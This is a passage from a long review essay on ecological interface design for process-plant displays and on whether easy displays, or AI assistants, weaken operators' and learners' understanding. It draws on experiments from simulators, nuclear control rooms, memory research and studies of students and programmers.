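In the normal trials, P+F users strayed further beyond the targets than P users did. That disadvantage was no longer significant in the altered trials, which is why the last row of the table looks so favourable to P+F.

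### Why a general advantage is not enough

Several earlier experiments had added faults to simulations, and Hajdukiewicz and Vicente wrote that the results had consistently favoured ecological interfaces. They argued that these results did not show better adaptation to novelty, because a display that helps all the time will also help during a fault.

There is evidence that ecological interfaces have a general advantage. In *Revisiting three ecological interface design experiments to investigate performance and control stability*, Carrasco, Jamieson and St-Cyr (2014) reanalysed data from earlier experiments to study normal operation. In two of the experiments, people using the ecological interface reached their targets faster and controlled the plant more steadily while they were still learning to run it.

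Suppose P users take 10 minutes in familiar trials and 15 in unfamiliar ones, while P+F users take 8 and 12. The P+F users are faster in both, but novelty slows both groups by 50%. If the P+F users took only 10 minutes in the unfamiliar trials, novelty would slow them by 25%, and they would have adapted better. The effect of novelty would then depend on the display, which statisticians call an interaction.

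An interaction can appear or disappear depending on the units. In the first version of the example, novelty adds five minutes for P users and four for P+F users, but the percentage increase is the same for both. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente's result holds in either unit, because their P users were slower to begin with and also had the larger percentage increase.

Faults make it difficult to test for an interaction. A blocked valve affects only people who are using that valve, so the same fault can be harder for some people than for others. Researchers also usually score fault trials by diagnostic accuracy, which can't be measured in trials without a fault. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente instead changed the speed of every component. This gave everyone the same disturbance and allowed completion time to be used in all trials.

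However, this makes the experiment less like a real fault. The altered speeds were nearly new to the students, who had met them only in the second and fourth of their 80 trials. But every relation in the plant still held, including the balance of mass and energy, and the correct final settings had not changed.

That may be why two of the eight P users adapted well. They were the students who had worked out the rule for setting each heater from the demand on its reservoir. The rule gives the settings for a steady plant, which do not depend on how quickly the components respond. It would have failed if a reservoir had leaked, because the heater would also have had to warm the water that was escaping. The experiment is therefore good evidence that P+F helps people adapt to changes in timing, but only indirect evidence about faults.

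Hajdukiewicz and Vicente expected P+F to work by encouraging what they call higher-level control, in which the operator keeps the plant's mass and energy on a consistent course and varies the valve settings to suit the conditions. In lower-level control, the operator repeats the same settings as if following a recipe. The researchers measured this by calculating how much each person's path varied from one trial to the next.

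Six of the eight P+F users varied less than the median in mass and energy, compared with two of the eight P users. For component settings, two of the P+F users and six of the P users varied less than the median. Both results are in the predicted direction, but each has a *p*-value of 0.13, which means that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

The students' written instructions for running the plant fit the explanation better. After the altered trials, all eight P+F users described different methods for different speeds, compared with three of the eight P users. But these are the students' own accounts of what they did, and P+F may also have made their methods easier to describe.

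### Scrambled scales

To test how much the graphics mattered, Hajdukiewicz and Vicente trained 16 new participants on P+F for 60 trials. In the last 20 trials, the plant behaved normally but some of the scales on the screen changed unpredictably. The altered scales were on the mass and energy graphics for half the participants and on the individual components for the rest.

The line in the mass graphic is reliable only when the inflow and outflow bars use the same scale. If 5 kg/s is flowing both in and out, but the inflow scale at the top runs to 20 kg/s and the outflow scale at the bottom runs to 10 kg/s, the inflow bar covers a quarter of its scale and the outflow bar covers half. The line then leans as though the reservoir were emptying. Someone can still work out from the scales that the flows are equal, but can no longer see it at a glance.

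For people with altered balance graphics, completion times rose by 33% and the time spent oscillating around the targets rose by 228%. The increases for people with altered component scales were 14% and 110%. Seven of the eight people with altered component scales said afterwards that they still used the balance graphics or similar features, compared with three of the eight with altered balance graphics.

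These results show that experienced users had come to depend on the shape of the balance graphics, but it is less certain that the shape gave P+F users their advantage in the first experiment. Someone who has spent 60 trials straightening a line will naturally struggle when the line becomes misleading, and might do better without it. A fairer test would include a group who learned from the start with the same flows and balances shown only as numbers.

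Again there were two exceptions among the eight people with altered balance graphics. Both seemed unaffected, and both reported working out the missing information by arithmetic. One raised the first heater by one unit for every unit of demand, the same rule the successful P users had found. Reasoning could replace the graphics in this small plant, where the sums were easy, but an operator in a large plant would have many more sums to do.

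### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested structural displays at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. They used a detailed simulator of a working 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor plant and recruited six licensed crews from that plant. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The structural displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the six turbine operators.

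The researchers compared three types of display. The Traditional displays were computer versions of the plant's original wall panels. The Advanced displays kept the same mimic diagrams, but process experts had added some graphics and small trend charts. The Ecological displays showed mass and energy information as well as the components. Including the Advanced displays made the study a stricter test of the Ecological ones, which were compared with a good mimic display as well as an old one.

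Each crew worked through six scenarios. Three were "procedure-guided", meaning the operators could resolve the problem by following plant procedures. The other three were "knowledge-based", meaning no procedure would resolve the problem. The researchers divided each scenario into a detection phase of five to ten minutes, before the first alarm, and a mitigation phase that usually lasted 30 to 40 minutes.

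A process expert watched the turbine operators and gave them points for actions that experts had identified beforehand as part of a good response. The experts had therefore worked out a response to every event, including the knowledge-based events, which had no procedure. Those events were unanticipated only for the operators and the people who wrote the plant's procedures.

The Ecological displays had a marked advantage in one of the four situations:

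| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure available | Little difference | Little difference |
| No procedure | Ecological displays better | Little difference |

This pattern is a three-way interaction, because the effect of the display depended on both the type of scenario and the phase. Lau and colleagues reported *F*(2, 9) = 6.08 and *p* = 0.02 for the interaction. The variation associated with it was about six times the background variation, and an *F* value at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if there were no real interaction. The interaction accounted for 12% of the total variance in the scores. Averaged over all the situations, the type of display made no significant difference (*p* = 0.41).

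A display that helps operators before the first alarm could be very useful. An operator who notices a leak while the controller is still compensating for it has time to respond before dozens of alarms are sounding.

Lau and colleagues had expected the advantage to continue after the first alarm, and suggested two reasons why it did not. One was that operators spend much of the mitigation phase carrying out a plan they have already made, so they need a display that helps them reason less than they did before. The other was that the researchers had not designed a new way of operating the controls, so operators with the Ecological displays used the same controls as everyone else and may have behaved similarly.

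Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment was too small to test them. Each turbine operator worked with each combination of display and scenario type only once, so every average comes from just six scores. One operator doing unusually well for ten minutes could noticeably change an average. The researchers had predicted that the displays would help most when there was no procedure, but not that they would stop helping at the first alarm.

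The number of tests is another reason for caution. The analysis tested seven effects, one for each factor and each combination of factors. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05.

However, the experiment may have underestimated what the Ecological displays could do. The crews had about seven hours of training in total, while the Traditional displays were based on their own plant's panels. The Ecological displays also did not cover every process, and operators had to go back to the Traditional ones for the rest.

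#### Adjusting for workload

This result is based on the process expert's scores after Lau and colleagues adjusted them for workload, which operators rated after each phase by answering five questions about how difficult it had been. The adjustment was meant to separate how well a display supported problem solving from how busy the scenario kept the operator. For instance, some scenarios required many simple actions in a short time, while others required a few complicated ones.

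Adjusting for workload makes sense if workload depends only on the scenario, but here it also depended on the display. Operators reported lower workload with the Advanced and Ecological displays than with the Traditional ones. If a display improves performance partly by making the work easier, the adjustment removes some of the benefit the researchers want to measure. One of the five workload questions asked about vague displays and missing process information, so operators were partly rating the displays themselves.

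The adjustment was probably modest. Workload ratings and performance scores correlated at 0.31, so the ratings could account for only about a tenth of the variance in performance. But in a sample this small, even a modest adjustment can determine whether a result is significant. The three-way interaction describes how operators would compare if they all reported the same workload. A plant manager choosing a display would also want to see the unadjusted comparison.

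#### What the operators knew about the plant

The same experiment included measures of situation awareness, which is an operator's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Burns, Skraaning and colleagues (2008) analysed these measures in *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* and found a similar pattern. They reported that the Ecological displays had an advantage in scenarios beyond those the plant was designed for, where operators could not rely on procedures, but not in scenarios that had procedures.

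The awareness and performance results agree, which is reassuring, but they came from the same crews and scenarios, so one does not replicate the other. An operator who happened to understand one scenario well would probably score highly on both.

Kwok, who also worked with Burns on the awareness results, was more cautious in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant* (2007). Kwok used three measures with six licensed crews from Forsmark 3, a Swedish plant. The operators reached "moderate to good" awareness with the new displays, comparable to that of operators using traditional ones. Kwok expected awareness to improve with more training and experience. Both accounts could be right, since an advantage in only some scenarios can disappear in an overall comparison.

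### Adding information about the task

An operator can know that something is wrong without knowing what to do next. In *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, Jamieson (2007) compared a petrochemical plant's existing displays with two ecological interfaces. One was based only on an analysis of how the plant works, and the other also drew on an analysis of operators' tasks. Professional operators used the displays in an industrial simulator to monitor the process and to diagnose and respond to several kinds of event.

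Operators using either ecological interface finished sooner and took fewer control actions than those using the existing displays. Only operators with the combined interface also diagnosed faults better and had better performance scores.

The gain in speed is valuable, and the smaller number of actions suggests that operators made fewer corrections they later had to undo. But ecological interface design is meant to help operators reason about faults, and the display of plant structure improved diagnosis only when Jamieson added information about tasks. That information may have led operators to the right checks, or helped them use what they could already see about the plant. Jamieson did not test an interface that added only task information to the existing displays, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement depended on the display of plant structure.

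Jamieson's results fit fairly well with those from Halden, where the Ecological displays helped operators before the first alarm but not while they were dealing with the problem. Lau and colleagues also suggested building procedural support into future displays. Operators may need to see the plant's structure to notice an unfamiliar problem, and further support to find its cause and choose a response.

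### Missing and faulty sensors

A structural display depends on more readings than a mimic display does, and on those readings being consistent with each other. If the reservoir's inflow meter reads too high, a mimic display that includes the meter shows one wrong number, while a structural display shows a wrong inflow, a line at the wrong angle and a wrong figure for incoming energy. The operator may notice that the graphics don't match the reservoir level, but then has to explain more than one misleading graphic.

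In *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, Reising (1999) studied this problem in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Some versions of the ecological interface had dedicated sensors for the quantities on the screen, while others calculated them from measurements taken elsewhere in the plant. Sensor failures did not harm people's control of the plant in steady operation, whether they used the ecological interface or a mimic display.

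Diagnosis depended more on the sensors than detection did. The ecological interface seemed to help people diagnose problems when it had dedicated sensors. When it relied on distant measurements, people using it were still good at detecting problems and reasoning about them in general terms, but their diagnoses were less accurate. A calculated value can be consistent with the symptoms and still lead an operator to the wrong part of the plant.

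Reising found no average advantage for the ecological interface in either diagnosis or control. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a real difference between the two displays. Still, the record is less consistent than Hajdukiewicz and Vicente's account of the earlier fault experiments suggests. Reising thought the interface might improve if its designers also analysed its users' activities, and Jamieson later did something close to this.

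Reising and Sanderson then compared the two kinds of display with a full set of sensors and with a minimal one. The ecological interface with the full set gave the best diagnoses of the four combinations. With the minimal set, its users lost more accuracy than users of the mimic display did. They ended up slightly less accurate than the mimic display's users, but this difference was not statistically significant.

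Reising and Sanderson also found an interaction, but theirs favours the mimic display, because a shortage of sensors harmed users of the ecological interface more. In Hajdukiewicz and Vicente's study, changes in the plant's timing harmed P users more. An older plant may have only the sensors that its controllers and alarms need. If its managers add balance graphics without buying more sensors, they may get little or none of the benefit that researchers found in simulations where every value was available.

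Sensor noise seems to be less of a problem. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually increased the noise in some of the sensors in DURESS III, a later version of the simulation. People using the ecological interface reached their targets faster at every level of noise, and had fewer and shorter oscillations around them. Vicente and Rasmussen had called for experiments on this question two decades earlier.

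The study by St-Cyr and colleagues does not remove the concern about missing or faulty sensors. Random noise pushes a reading up and down, so someone watching the line can estimate its average position. Averaging 25 independent readings reduces the random error to a fifth, but if a meter always reads 1 kg/s too high, the average of 1,000 readings will also be 1 kg/s too high. The study also measured how well people controlled the plant, while the trouble in Reising's work was with diagnosis. An operator can keep a plant steady with a faulty meter without knowing which meter is at fault.

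### How far the results extend

Bennett and Flach (2019) concluded in their review, *Ecological Interface Design: Thirty-Plus Years of Refinement, Progress, and Potential*, that the method had been "remarkably successful" at improving performance in work governed by physical laws, such as process control. The review covers far more research than the few experiments described here, but its conclusion concerns performance in general. By Hajdukiewicz and Vicente's argument, a general improvement does not show that operators adapt better to unforeseen events.

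Much of the evidence also comes from a small circle of researchers. Vicente, Jamieson, Lau and St-Cyr all worked at the University of Toronto, and Burns collaborated with them from nearby Waterloo. Even Reising, who reported the least favourable results, wrote his dissertation under Penelope Sanderson, who also supervised Vicente's. These connections are no reason to dismiss their findings, particularly as they published unfavourable ones too. But people who have spent years on a method are likely to apply it better than an ordinary design team, so a plant that hires a contractor to draw its balance graphics may see a smaller benefit.

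Bennett and Flach also found that researchers had largely ignored tasks that depend on people's intentions, such as searching for information. A reservoir obeys the conservation of mass whatever its operator wants, so a designer can display that relation and the operator can check readings against it after an unforeseen fault. Someone searching an archive may change their mind halfway through about what they are looking for, and no physical law determines what the screen should show when they do.

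## Does memory research say that easy displays teach less?

The students and operators in these experiments always had a display in front of them, but Bainbridge's doubt about learning concerns what operators still know without one. She relied on the finding that thinking about meaning helps people remember. That finding is sound, but applying it to a control room requires several more inferences, some more secure than others.

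### Levels of processing

In the 1960s, most psychologists explained memory as a series of stores that information passes through. *Levels of Processing* (Craik and Lockhart, 1972) proposed instead that a memory is a by-product of perceiving something. Someone who reads a word may take in only the shapes of its letters, or may go on to its sound and its meaning. The closer the processing gets to meaning, the "deeper" it is and the longer the memory lasts. Wanting to remember makes little difference by itself.

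*Depth of Processing and the Retention of Words in Episodic Memory* (Craik and Tulving, 1975) reports ten experiments that tested the idea. In the second, 24 students believed they were taking part in a study of perception and reaction speed. On each trial a student heard a question and, two seconds later, saw a five-letter noun for a fifth of a second. Some questions were about the typeface, such as whether the word was in capitals. Others were about whether the word rhymed with another word, or whether it would fit a sentence such as "He met a ___ in the street". The student pressed a key for yes or no. After 60 words, the students took a surprise test in which they had to pick out, from a list of 180 words, the ones they had seen.

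The students recognised 81% of the words that had fitted a sentence, but only 15% of the words for which the answer to the typeface question was yes. When the answer was no, they recognised 49% of the words from the sentence questions and 19% of those from the typeface questions. Craik and Tulving thought that a word and a sentence it fits form a single unit, which gives people more to remember the word by. In a later experiment, more elaborate sentences improved recall, but only of words that fitted them.

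The sentence questions also took longer to answer, so the students might have had more time to learn those words. Craik and Tulving tested this with a slow but shallow task, in which students decided whether a word matched a pattern of consonants and vowels (CCVVC for "brain"). Each decision took about 1.7 seconds, twice as long as the sentence question. Yet the students recognised only 57% of the words that matched the pattern, compared with 82% of those that fitted a sentence. They would have scored 33% by guessing.

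*Levels of processing* (Ekuni, Vaz and Amodeo Bueno, 2011) describes another experiment in the series, in which students earned money for each word they recalled. They recalled more of the words they had sorted by meaning, even when the other words were worth more.

Routine monitoring can resemble the typeface task, because an operator can see that a needle is inside a green band without considering what the needle measures. More work with the readings does not necessarily help. Bainbridge warned that operators who have to copy readings into a log can write the numbers down without noticing what they are.

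### How to measure depth, and what to test

Craik and Tulving saw that their theory risked circular reasoning, because it is easy to call anything people remember well "deeply processed". Alan Baddeley pressed this objection in 1978, pointing out that researchers had no independent measure of depth. The consonant task had ruled out processing time, the obvious candidate, by showing that a slow task can be shallow. Baddeley also doubted that the mind works through a fixed series of stages. As Ekuni and colleagues recount, Lockhart and Craik replied that the order of the stages mattered less than the kind of analysis a person ends up making.

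That reply defends the experiments against the charge of circularity, because the question participants are given determines what they have to think about before anyone tests their memory. It is less helpful to a display designer, because nobody asks an operator a set question at each glance. A researcher who infers how deeply an operator thought from what the operator later remembers is again using circular reasoning. A designer can avoid this by stating in advance which question a display makes the operator answer. For example, "Is the needle in the band?" and "Will the tank be full before the end of the shift?" are different questions, even if both concern the same meter.

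Morris, Bransford and Franks raised another objection in 1977. Memory tests usually ask which words a person has met before, and thinking about meaning might be good preparation for that test without being good for every test. They had people judge whether words fitted sentences or rhymed with other words. Some people then took an ordinary recognition test. Others saw new words and had to say which ones rhymed with a word from the first part. The results for words that had fitted the sentence or the rhyme were:

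| First task | Correct on the ordinary test | Correct on the rhyme test |
|---|---|---|
| Does it fit the sentence? | 84% | 33% |
| Does it rhyme? | 63% | 49% |

The "shallow" task prepared people better for a test about sound. Morris and colleagues called this transfer-appropriate processing, meaning that practice helps to the extent that it uses the same mental processes as the later test. McDaniel, Friedman and Bourne (1978) found a similar reversal in *Remembering the levels of information in words* when they tested memory for how words had looked.

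Lockhart and Craik later defended levels of processing against this objection by arguing that thinking about meaning links a memory to more cues, so people can retrieve it in more situations. The table gives them some support, since the sentence task followed by the ordinary test produced the highest score. But operators need different kinds of memory for different tasks. An operator who must recognise the look of a familiar alarm pattern needs something like the rhyme task, while explaining a falling level requires having thought about flows.

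### When help improves practice and weakens learning

Bainbridge cited only research on depth, but three other lines of work are closer to a display that does part of the operator's thinking.

In a typical experiment on the generation effect, people either read a pair of words such as "hot – cold" or see "hot – c___" and supply the missing word. They later remember the words they supplied better than those they read. In a 2007 meta-analysis of 86 studies, Bertsch and colleagues found an average advantage of 0.4 standard deviations, which would place a typical person who supplied the words ahead of about two-thirds of those who read them. By analogy, an operator who subtracts the outflow from the inflow might remember the result, and perhaps the reason for it, better than one who reads the difference off the screen.

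This effect depends on the test too. *Larry Jacoby*, an appreciation of the psychologist's early research, describes an experiment in which people tried to identify briefly flashed words. They identified 60% of new words, 67% of words they had earlier generated and 82% of words they had earlier read without context. On a direct test of memory, they did better on the words they had generated than on those they had read.

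Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for conditions that make practice harder but improve what people retain, such as spreading practice out, mixing different kinds of problem and recalling material instead of rereading it. In a 2006 experiment by Roediger and Karpicke, some students spent four periods studying a short passage, while others studied it for one period and spent three trying to recall it. The students who only studied remembered more after five minutes (83% against 71%) but less after a week (40% against 61%).

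Bjork considered a difficulty desirable only if the learner can overcome it and it exercises something the learner will need later.

The guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed in 1984, applies a similar idea to movement. Frequent feedback steers learners to the right action, but they may come to depend on it and never learn to judge their own errors. Schmidt and colleagues tested this in 1989 with a rapid arm movement that had to take a set time. Some people received their timing error after every attempt, while others received a summary after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. During practice, people who waited longer for feedback generally made larger errors. In a delayed test without feedback, the order reversed, and those who had waited longest did best. Schmidt and Wulf reported a similar drawback in 1997 for continuous feedback during the movement, which is closer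 to what an operator's screen provides.

Later work has not supported a general rule that less feedback is better. In a 1998 study, Wulf, Shea and Matschiner trained people on a ski simulator, a whole-body task, and found that frequent feedback improved learning. A 2022 meta-analysis by McKay and colleagues did not find clear evidence that reducing the frequency of feedback generally helps people learn movements, though many of the experiments were small. Complex tasks may already be difficult enough without reducing feedback. Running a plant is closer in complexity to the ski simulator than to the timed arm movement, so the guidance hypothesis supports Bainbridge less than it first appears to.

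### Bainbridge's inference, step by step

Bainbridge put her doubt in a few sentences and left some of the reasoning unstated. Written out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People remember information better when they have thought about its meaning.
2. This applies to an operator's knowledge of a process as well as to words in an experiment.
3. An operator who can take in a display without effort thinks less about the process.
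4. The operator will need the missing knowledge in an abnormal condition.

Meaning has a large effect on memory, and despite criticism this finding still holds when the later test is about meaning. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault is such a test, because the operator has to know what the readings indicate about the plant.

It is less certain that the effect extends to process knowledge. Craik and Tulving's students saw unrelated words, most of them once, for a fraction of a second. An operator sees the same plant for years and has to know how its parts affect one another. The students also already knew what the words meant, whereas a new operator may not know why a tank's level matters, and so cannot think about it "deeply" however hard the display is to read.

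Years of exposure may not make up for shallow attention. When Nickerson and Adams asked Americans to draw a penny from memory in 1979, participants typically put only three of its eight main features in the right place. People can use pennies every day without needing to know which way Lincoln faces. Operators who control a plant by hand have an advantage, because a wrong idea about the process has visible consequences. When automation controls the plant, operators are more like people using pennies, because they can do their routine work without an accurate idea of the process.

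The link between an effortless display and less thought is the weakest of the four steps, because a display can be hard to use for reasons unrelated to the process. Suppose one meter shows 480 kilograms a minute entering a reservoir and another shows 18 tonnes an hour leaving it. The operator must convert both figures to see that the reservoir gains 3 kilograms a second. Like the consonant task, this conversion takes effort that does not help with learning the relevant material, since it teaches the operator only about units.

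Experiments on hard-to-read type also suggest that making material harder to read does not in itself help people remember it. In 2011, Diemand-Yauman and colleagues reported that students learned more from material in awkward fonts, supposedly because they had to read it more carefully. But when Xie and colleagues combined 25 studies of hard-to-read type in 2018, the average benefit for recall was practically zero, and people took longer to read. So Bainbridge's argument gives a designer no reason to make the figures smaller or the colours duller.

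A display that converts the units and draws the mass balance removes the arithmetic, which is probably no loss, but it also removes a reason to think about the flows. The effect on learning depends on whether the operator uses the freed attention to think more about the process, or just glances at the graphic and thinks about something else.

Bainbridge reported evidence that the same help can reduce or increase thought, although it concerned an autopilot and not a display. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using the autopilot said they planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. In an emergency with the aircraft itself, pilots using the autopilot said they planned more deeply, and the researchers suggested that it had freed them to think. The effect depended on whether the autopilot seemed to take care of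 the problem. In months of normal running, an operator has few plainly unsolved problems to think about.

An operator needs the missing knowledge only in abnormal conditions where the display is not enough. Transfer-appropriate processing makes Bainbridge's worry about those conditions more precise. Years of keeping lines upright are good practice for that task but may be poor practice for working out what has happened when the lines do not match the state of the plant, even if the operator remembers every detail of the display.

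Memory research supports the claim that easy displays teach less when the display answers the operator's question about the process, but gives the claim almost no support when the display is merely easier to read. Even in the first case, an operator who uses the saved effort to think may not learn less.

### Learning with AI help

Two recent experiments are closer to Bainbridge's question than the word-list experiments, because people practised a skill with help that made it easier and then had to perform it without that help.

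Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had a chat assistant based on GPT-4 that would answer whatever they asked. A third group of classes had a tutor version, which had the correct solutions and instructions from teachers to give hints without revealing the answer.

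| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

The students with the tutor had the most success in practice and lost nothing measurable, which suggests that the harm came from being able to get an answer without working on the problem, not from success itself. Students with the plain assistant often just asked it for the answer. However, its answers were correct only about half the time, so some of the harm may have come from bad explanations. The tutor's users did far better than the control group in practice, but no better once the tutor was gone.

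*AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a test of a more structured AI tutor, run by the tutor's developers. Learners' immediate gains were 0.56 of a standard deviation larger than with a plain assistant (plausible range 0.10 to 1.05). The tutor's advantage over a language model acting as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin studied 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, who knew the Python language but not a library called Trio. Each had to write two short programs with Trio and then take a quiz without help. Half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code. The researchers told everyone about the quiz in advance.

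The programmers with the assistant scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The averages conceal large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the users into six patterns. Those who had the assistant write all the code, drifted into doing so, or repeatedly asked it to fix their errors averaged below 40% on the quiz. Three patterns went with averages of 65% or more:

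- **Asking only about concepts.** Seven people wrote the code and fixed the errors themselves. They were also faster than any other group except those who handed over all the work.
- **Asking for code and an explanation together.** Three people did this, and reading the explanations took them longer.
- **Generating the code first and then asking about it.** Two people did this. Their work looked much like full delegation until they began checking that they understood the result.

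These comparisons are weak evidence at best, because the groups were tiny and people chose how to work. Someone who asks about concepts may be more curious or already know more, and might have done well without any assistant.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) is a much larger study with the same difficulty. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, and linked them to the entry lists of supervised competitions that ban AI. The results were consistent with qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI to complement their practice and excluding those who used it as a substitute. But the paper inferred AI use from signs such as fewer attempts per problem, and programmers who are simply improving show the same signs.

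Learners cannot always tell when help makes them learn less. Most participants in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a qualitative study of junior software developers, thought learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. But the Turkish students who used the plain assistant did not think they had learned less, although their exam scores were lower. Operators' survey answers about whether a display has taught them the process could therefore be badly wrong in either direction.

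### How far a control room resembles a classroom

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI help can raise immediate performance while unassisted ability stays flat or falls, depending heavily on how people interact with the AI. It does not treat this as proof that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. There are also other reasons to be cautious about applying the finding to operators.

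A chat assistant can supply a finished program or a solved equation, while a balance graphic shows a relation between readings and the operator still has to decide what is wrong and what to do. The graphic is more like the tutor's hints than the plain assistant's answers. The command display in the icing study, which told pilots which action to take, is closer to the plain assistant.

Operators also differ from the learners in these experiments. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had about an hour with an unfamiliar library, and the students took each exam straight after practising. Operators have usually trained for months before they work alone, and then spend years with the same plant. This longer experience could reduce the loss, because they have many chances to learn from colleagues and events, or increase it, because skills fade and an operator may go for months without having to explain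 anything. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show which is more likely.

Finding errors in code is the part of the study most like diagnosing a plant, because both require a person to notice that the system is not working properly, think of possible causes and check them. The programmers without an assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them, which Shen and Tamkin thought probably helped them on the quiz. Operators of a reliable automated plant get little of this practice whatever their displays look like, so poor diagnosis in an emergency would not by itself show that the display was to blame.

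A plant is also less tidy than a program or a school exercise, because it keeps changing while the operator thinks and its sensors can be wrong. A mathematics problem stays the same and includes all the information the student needs. The exam questions in Turkey closely resembled the practice problems, so even the students who did well had not shown that they could solve a kind of problem they had not been taught, as an operator must in an unanticipated event.

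## Do operators learn the process from the display?

Researchers can test what people have learned from a display by taking it away, much as the Turkish students lost their chat assistant before the exam. Few have done this with people who supervise a process, and most of their studies are very small.

### Six months with a simulated plant

Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1994), in *Ecological interface design and operator competencies*, expected operators using an ecological interface to learn correct models of the system and to run it with "far less cognitive effort". Bainbridge had doubted that these two benefits would occur together.

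They tested the idea on DURESS II, the simulated plant with two reservoirs. Two groups ran the plant almost daily for six months, one with the mimic display (P) and the other with the display that adds flows and balance graphics (P+F). *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, one of several papers from the study, lists the tasks as starting up, tuning and shutting down the plant, and managing routine and non-routine faults. Few people can give half a year to an experiment, and each group had only a handful of members.

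Overall, the P+F users detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them sooner. But people varied widely, and in groups this small one quick learner can change the average. These results also come mainly from people who could see their display, so they don't show what anyone would have known without it.

To find that out, the researchers asked for "control recipes". Hajdukiewicz and Vicente later used the same method, asking for instructions detailed enough that someone who had never seen the plant could run it the same way. One person might write "set the first heater to 7 and wait", and another "match the inflow to the demand, then add enough heat for that flow". Both recipes work under normal conditions, but only the second still works when the demand changes.

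*A longitudinal study of the effects of ecological interface design* (Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente, 1998) examined what the participants had learned. The results were mixed, according to *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces* (Borst, Visser and colleagues, 2019). Some P+F users organised their knowledge around the plant's functions and goals. Others thought little about what the graphics meant, so their knowledge was shallow and they depended on the interface. None of the participants had been trained beforehand, so they had to discover for themselves how the plant worked.

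After six months with the P+F display, some users had learned a good deal about the process, but others did not understand it deeply. Bainbridge's worry seems to have been justified for the second group.

The recipes are an imperfect measure of that knowledge. Borst and colleagues point out that people wrote them after the event and may have described a more orderly method than they had used. And because a recipe covers how to run a working plant, someone could write an excellent one and still have no idea what to suspect if the reservoir stopped filling.

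At the end of the six months, the two groups swapped interfaces. Only the group that moved from P to P+F had to learn new graphics, because the P+F screen contains a mimic diagram with the balance graphics beside it. The group that moved to P lost the balance graphics but kept the diagram, so little on the screen was new to them.

The switch from P+F to P is the closest the study came to addressing Bainbridge's question, but performance after the switch is hard to interpret. Someone who understands the mass balance may still need a few sessions to get used to working it out from other readings, and someone who has only memorized a rule for the heater settings may do well straight away. The best comparison is with people who had used P all along, but they had six months' practice at what the newcomers had to do. If former P+F users could diagnose an unfamiliar fault on the P display as well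 as this group, that would be strong evidence that they had learned something from the graphics.

### Why the same graphics teach some people more

The six-month study was part of a three-year programme of four long experiments by Vicente's group. The group investigated four factors, which were the content of the interface, its form, the type of training, and the abilities people already had. Training and existing abilities matter for Bainbridge's question because people who spent six months with the same graphics learned very different amounts from them.

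Cognitive style is one relevant ability. Torenvliet, Jamieson and Vicente reported in 2000 that "holists", who look for the overall pattern first, tend to pick up information from an ecological interface more easily than "serialists", who work through a problem step by step. In a small experiment, most of the holists could end up in one group by chance, and the researchers might then attribute a difference between people to the display. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente guarded against this by testing everyone's cognitive style first and using the results to balance their two groups.

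People can also learn more by explaining things to themselves. In a 1994 experiment by Michelene Chi and colleagues, 14 eighth-grade students read a passage about the human circulatory system and explained each line as they went. Ten others only read the passage, twice. The students who explained gained more knowledge, and all of those who explained the most ended up with a correct model of how the blood circulates. The circulatory system has pumps, valves and flows, so the result is more relevant to a process plant than most classroom research.

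In 1998 Dianne Howie and Vicente applied this idea to DURESS II and studied the role of self-explanation in getting the most from an ecological interface. Self-explanation is promising because it restores some of the thinking that an easy display removes, without making the display harder to read. For example, after an operator straightens the line in the mass graphic, a trainer can ask why it was leaning. However, explaining might help people with a mimic display just as much. To find out whether the graphics add to the benefit of explaining, an experimenter would have to ask some users of each display to explain and not ask the others.

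### Air traffic control without the diagram

Borst and colleagues designed their experiment at Delft University of Technology to avoid two weaknesses of the six-month study. They gave all the students the same initial training, and had them think aloud while they worked instead of writing recipes afterwards. The task was simplified air traffic control, in which the students had to keep aircraft apart by changing their headings.

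One group trained with an ecological display called the Solution Space Diagram. It shows the speeds and headings that one aircraft could fly, with a triangle for each nearby aircraft covering those that would soon bring the two too close. An arrow marks the aircraft's present speed and heading. If the tip of the arrow is inside a triangle, the controller has to turn one of the two aircraft until the tip is outside all the triangles.

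Controllers often send the slower of two crossing aircraft behind the faster one. The diagram can show why this is a good rule, because a small turn moves the arrow into a large clear area on that side. But a student could follow the rule "move the arrow out of the triangle" without thinking about the traffic, and might then turn the slow aircraft across the front of the fast one.

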